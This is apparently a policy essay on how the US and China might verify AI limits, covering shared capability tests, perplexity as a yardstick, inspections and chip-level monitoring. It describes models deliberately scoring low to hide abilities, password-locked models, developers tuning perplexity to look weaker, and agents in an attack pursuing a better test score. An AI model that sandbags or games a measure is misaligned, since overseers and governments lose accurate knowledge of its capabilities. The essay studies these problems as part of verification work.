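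Some American officials may worry that sharing tests would help China advance. That depends on what they share. A description of how to check whether a model hides its abilities would do little to help a rival build a stronger model. A large set of hard programming problems with automatic marking would help more, because developers can train a model on the problems and reward it for each correct answer. Tests for biological weapons are riskier still, since the questions may reveal what a weapon-maker needs to know.

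*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether each kind of joint research would advance dangerous abilities, leak sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals. This seems like a good place to start, but a shared protocol without test questions or scores would do little to correct a government's mistaken belief about its rival.

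Karl Mueller describes the same difficulty in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Openness about AI can reduce a rival's suspicion, but it also tends to make the rival more capable. A country could reasonably accept a more capable rival in exchange for a test that stopped the rival's agents from escaping, because those agents might harm it next. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations that China has stolen AI technology.

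### Why a low score proves little

A test whose questions are kept secret can expose a country that exaggerates its AI's abilities, but not one that hides them. A model that can solve 80 problems out of 100 can deliberately fail 40 of those 80 and score 40, while a model that can solve only 40 can't score 80 unless it has seen the questions.

A company that wants investment, or a government that wants to deter an attack, would like a high score on a joint test, but would prefer a low one if a treaty imposed restrictions above a certain score. Joint tests would be most reassuring if American officials had been frightened by a Chinese company's boasts. They would do little to reassure an official who suspected a secret Chinese lead, since a country hiding a lead would want a low score.

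Researchers have found a partial remedy. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform badly unless the user's request contained a password. They found that a little more training, on a few examples of correct work, was often enough to restore the full ability without the password.

This works only if testers can retrain the model, which normally requires access to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A rival with a copy of the weights would have the model itself. Testers could retrain the model in a secure room in the country that owns it, but that country would still choose which model to provide.

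### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that does not depend on test questions.

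To measure perplexity, testers give a model a passage one piece at a time. Before each piece, the model assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If a passage has three pieces, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the calculation is:

**1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64**

**Cube root of 1/64 = 1/4**

**Perplexity = 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4**

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces. A model that gave each correct piece a probability of 1/2 would have a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2.

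Perplexity has advantages as a test for rivals to share. The testers can use tomorrow's newspapers, which no developer has trained on, and nobody has to decide what intelligence is. Unlike a benchmark with a maximum score, it can also measure further improvement in models that are already very good.

The two governments would still have to agree on how to calculate perplexity and which text to use. Models divide text into pieces in different ways, and this affects the result. If a second model split the same passage into six pieces and also gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although it had predicted the passage equally well. Testers can correct for this by calculating the result per character. The choice of text matters because a model trained mainly on Chinese might do well on the *People's Daily* and badly on the *New York Times*.

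A harder problem is that a model's perplexity does not indicate whether it has reached human level. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues had people and language models guess the next piece of a text. The people did worse than even fairly small models of the time, which nobody would call AGI. To limit how far AI may exceed people, states would therefore have to agree separately on which perplexity corresponds to which abilities.

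Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures for the measure and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections.

He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It mostly reflects the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later training teaches the model to carry out long tasks and use tools. The gap METR found between OpenAI's text-prediction figures and its broader scores supports this objection.

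Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. For example, suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 90%, for a perplexity of about 1.1. Its developer could adjust it to give that word only 60%, which would raise the perplexity to about 1.7 and make the model look weaker. If the model always writes its most likely word, it would still produce exactly the same text and be just as capable in use.

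His last objection is that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. That could be an unfortunate side effect. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of several it had begun training by reinforcement learning in May. Rewards can encourage behaviour like the agents' pursuit of a better test score, although the published facts don't prove that this training caused it.

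Perplexity might work better as one of several indicators that governments watch than as the limit itself. It is easy to measure and could reveal an unexpected jump in capability. But a company has much more reason to manipulate the number when a limit depends on it, and a rival government would have to trust the company to submit its real model.

### Why AI is in an arms-control "dead zone"

Any serious limit would need checking, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional inspections would fail. In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, they say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because it combines two features.

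AI is hard to inspect for two reasons. First, military and civilian AI look alike. A network of drones that monitors crops could, with small changes, search for soldiers. An inspector who saw the drones, or even the software, might not be able to tell which job they were for. Second, countries use AI throughout their economies and armed forces, so an inspector who looked closely enough to tell military from civilian uses could also learn business secrets or how to defeat other weapons.

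Nuclear inspections avoid this dilemma fairly well, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors checking an AI model would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and the country's plans for it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their argument holds even if both governments want a limit, since each may find the inspections more dangerous than having no agreement.

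Their alternative is to make military AI easier to recognise. Governments could require digital watermarks in it, run it on special chips or keep it on networks separate from civilian ones. They could also require military systems to record their reasoning in a form people can check. Inspectors could then look for these markers without examining everything else.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that Washington and Beijing could impose such rules by themselves, because companies and other countries matter too much. They propose a cartel of leading states and firms. Members would follow common standards, audit one another, and refuse to sell advanced military AI to outsiders that had not adopted the standards. Companies would join to win government contracts, keep access to valuable markets and get help with the cost of compliance.

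The cartel could make it easier to identify AI that members had openly declared to be military. It would be much less useful against a state that left the watermark off a secret weapon. Vaynman and Volpe expect cheating to become more costly once common standards are established, and an unmarked weapon would be clear evidence of bad faith if someone found it. But finding it would still require the kind of search that put AI in the dead zone.

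AGI makes the difficulty worse. Vaynman and Volpe define it as AI that can match people at most economically valuable work, and they stress that the same system could plan an economy or a war. A Chinese company could build such a system for ordinary business, with nothing to mark it as military and no intention to deceive, and still frighten Washington. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that breakthroughs towards AGI will be fairly visible because companies will want to publicise them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since kept their best models private for months, which weakens that assumption.

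### Checking how chips are used

Some researchers think inspectors could check the chips that run AI models instead of the models themselves, which contain secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, including Miles Brundage, describe six ways to do so. One uses security features built into the chips. Two attach separate devices that could record data passing between chips or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

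In rough outline, a country could declare its large data centres and what each one is doing, and the devices would make a sealed record of the work that nobody could alter later. Inspectors would choose parts of the record at random, and a secure computer that both countries trust would repeat the work in those parts. The computer would report only whether the results match the declaration, so the inspectors would never see the model.

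Random checks can detect even a small amount of forbidden training. If a country hid forbidden training in 1% of the recorded work and the computer checked 300 random parts, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden part (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Hiding less would lower the risk of detection, but it would also leave the country less computing power for the forbidden project.

This protects only against cheating on chips the inspectors know about. A chip of the same class as Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them in a secret building could complete 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A fairly small hidden data centre could therefore matter a great deal, and more so every year as training methods improved.

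Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so smaller projects could escape detection. They also warn that governments would need safeguards to stop whoever controlled the system from abusing it. Reinforcement learning can also look very similar to ordinary use by customers, because a model in training spends much of its time attempting tasks.

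Hardware could also enforce the rules. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues suggest putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that detects tampering. This processor would monitor the chip's work and could block a training run above an agreed size. Its design would be public so that both countries could check it for hidden functions, and they could update the rules as AI changed.

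The case would have to resist tampering by a government with excellent engineers and unlimited, unsupervised access to the hardware. The two countries would also have to agree on who could approve updates, since a hostile update might shut down a rival's data centres. Beijing has already shown how it might react. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

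China is also moving away from American hardware. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own supply. A control built only into American chips would therefore cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. Chinese and American chips would both need the second processor, and each country would have to inspect how the other made it.

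American export controls make even the first step, counting chips, harder. China would have to declare any smuggled chips, which would help the United States close the smuggling routes. China would therefore have a motive to hide them even if it intended to obey every limit on training, and American inspectors who found them would probably suspect a secret AGI project. The United States could promise not to use the declarations to enforce its export controls, but Chinese officials might not believe it, and the two governments have so far kept chip controls out of their AI talks.
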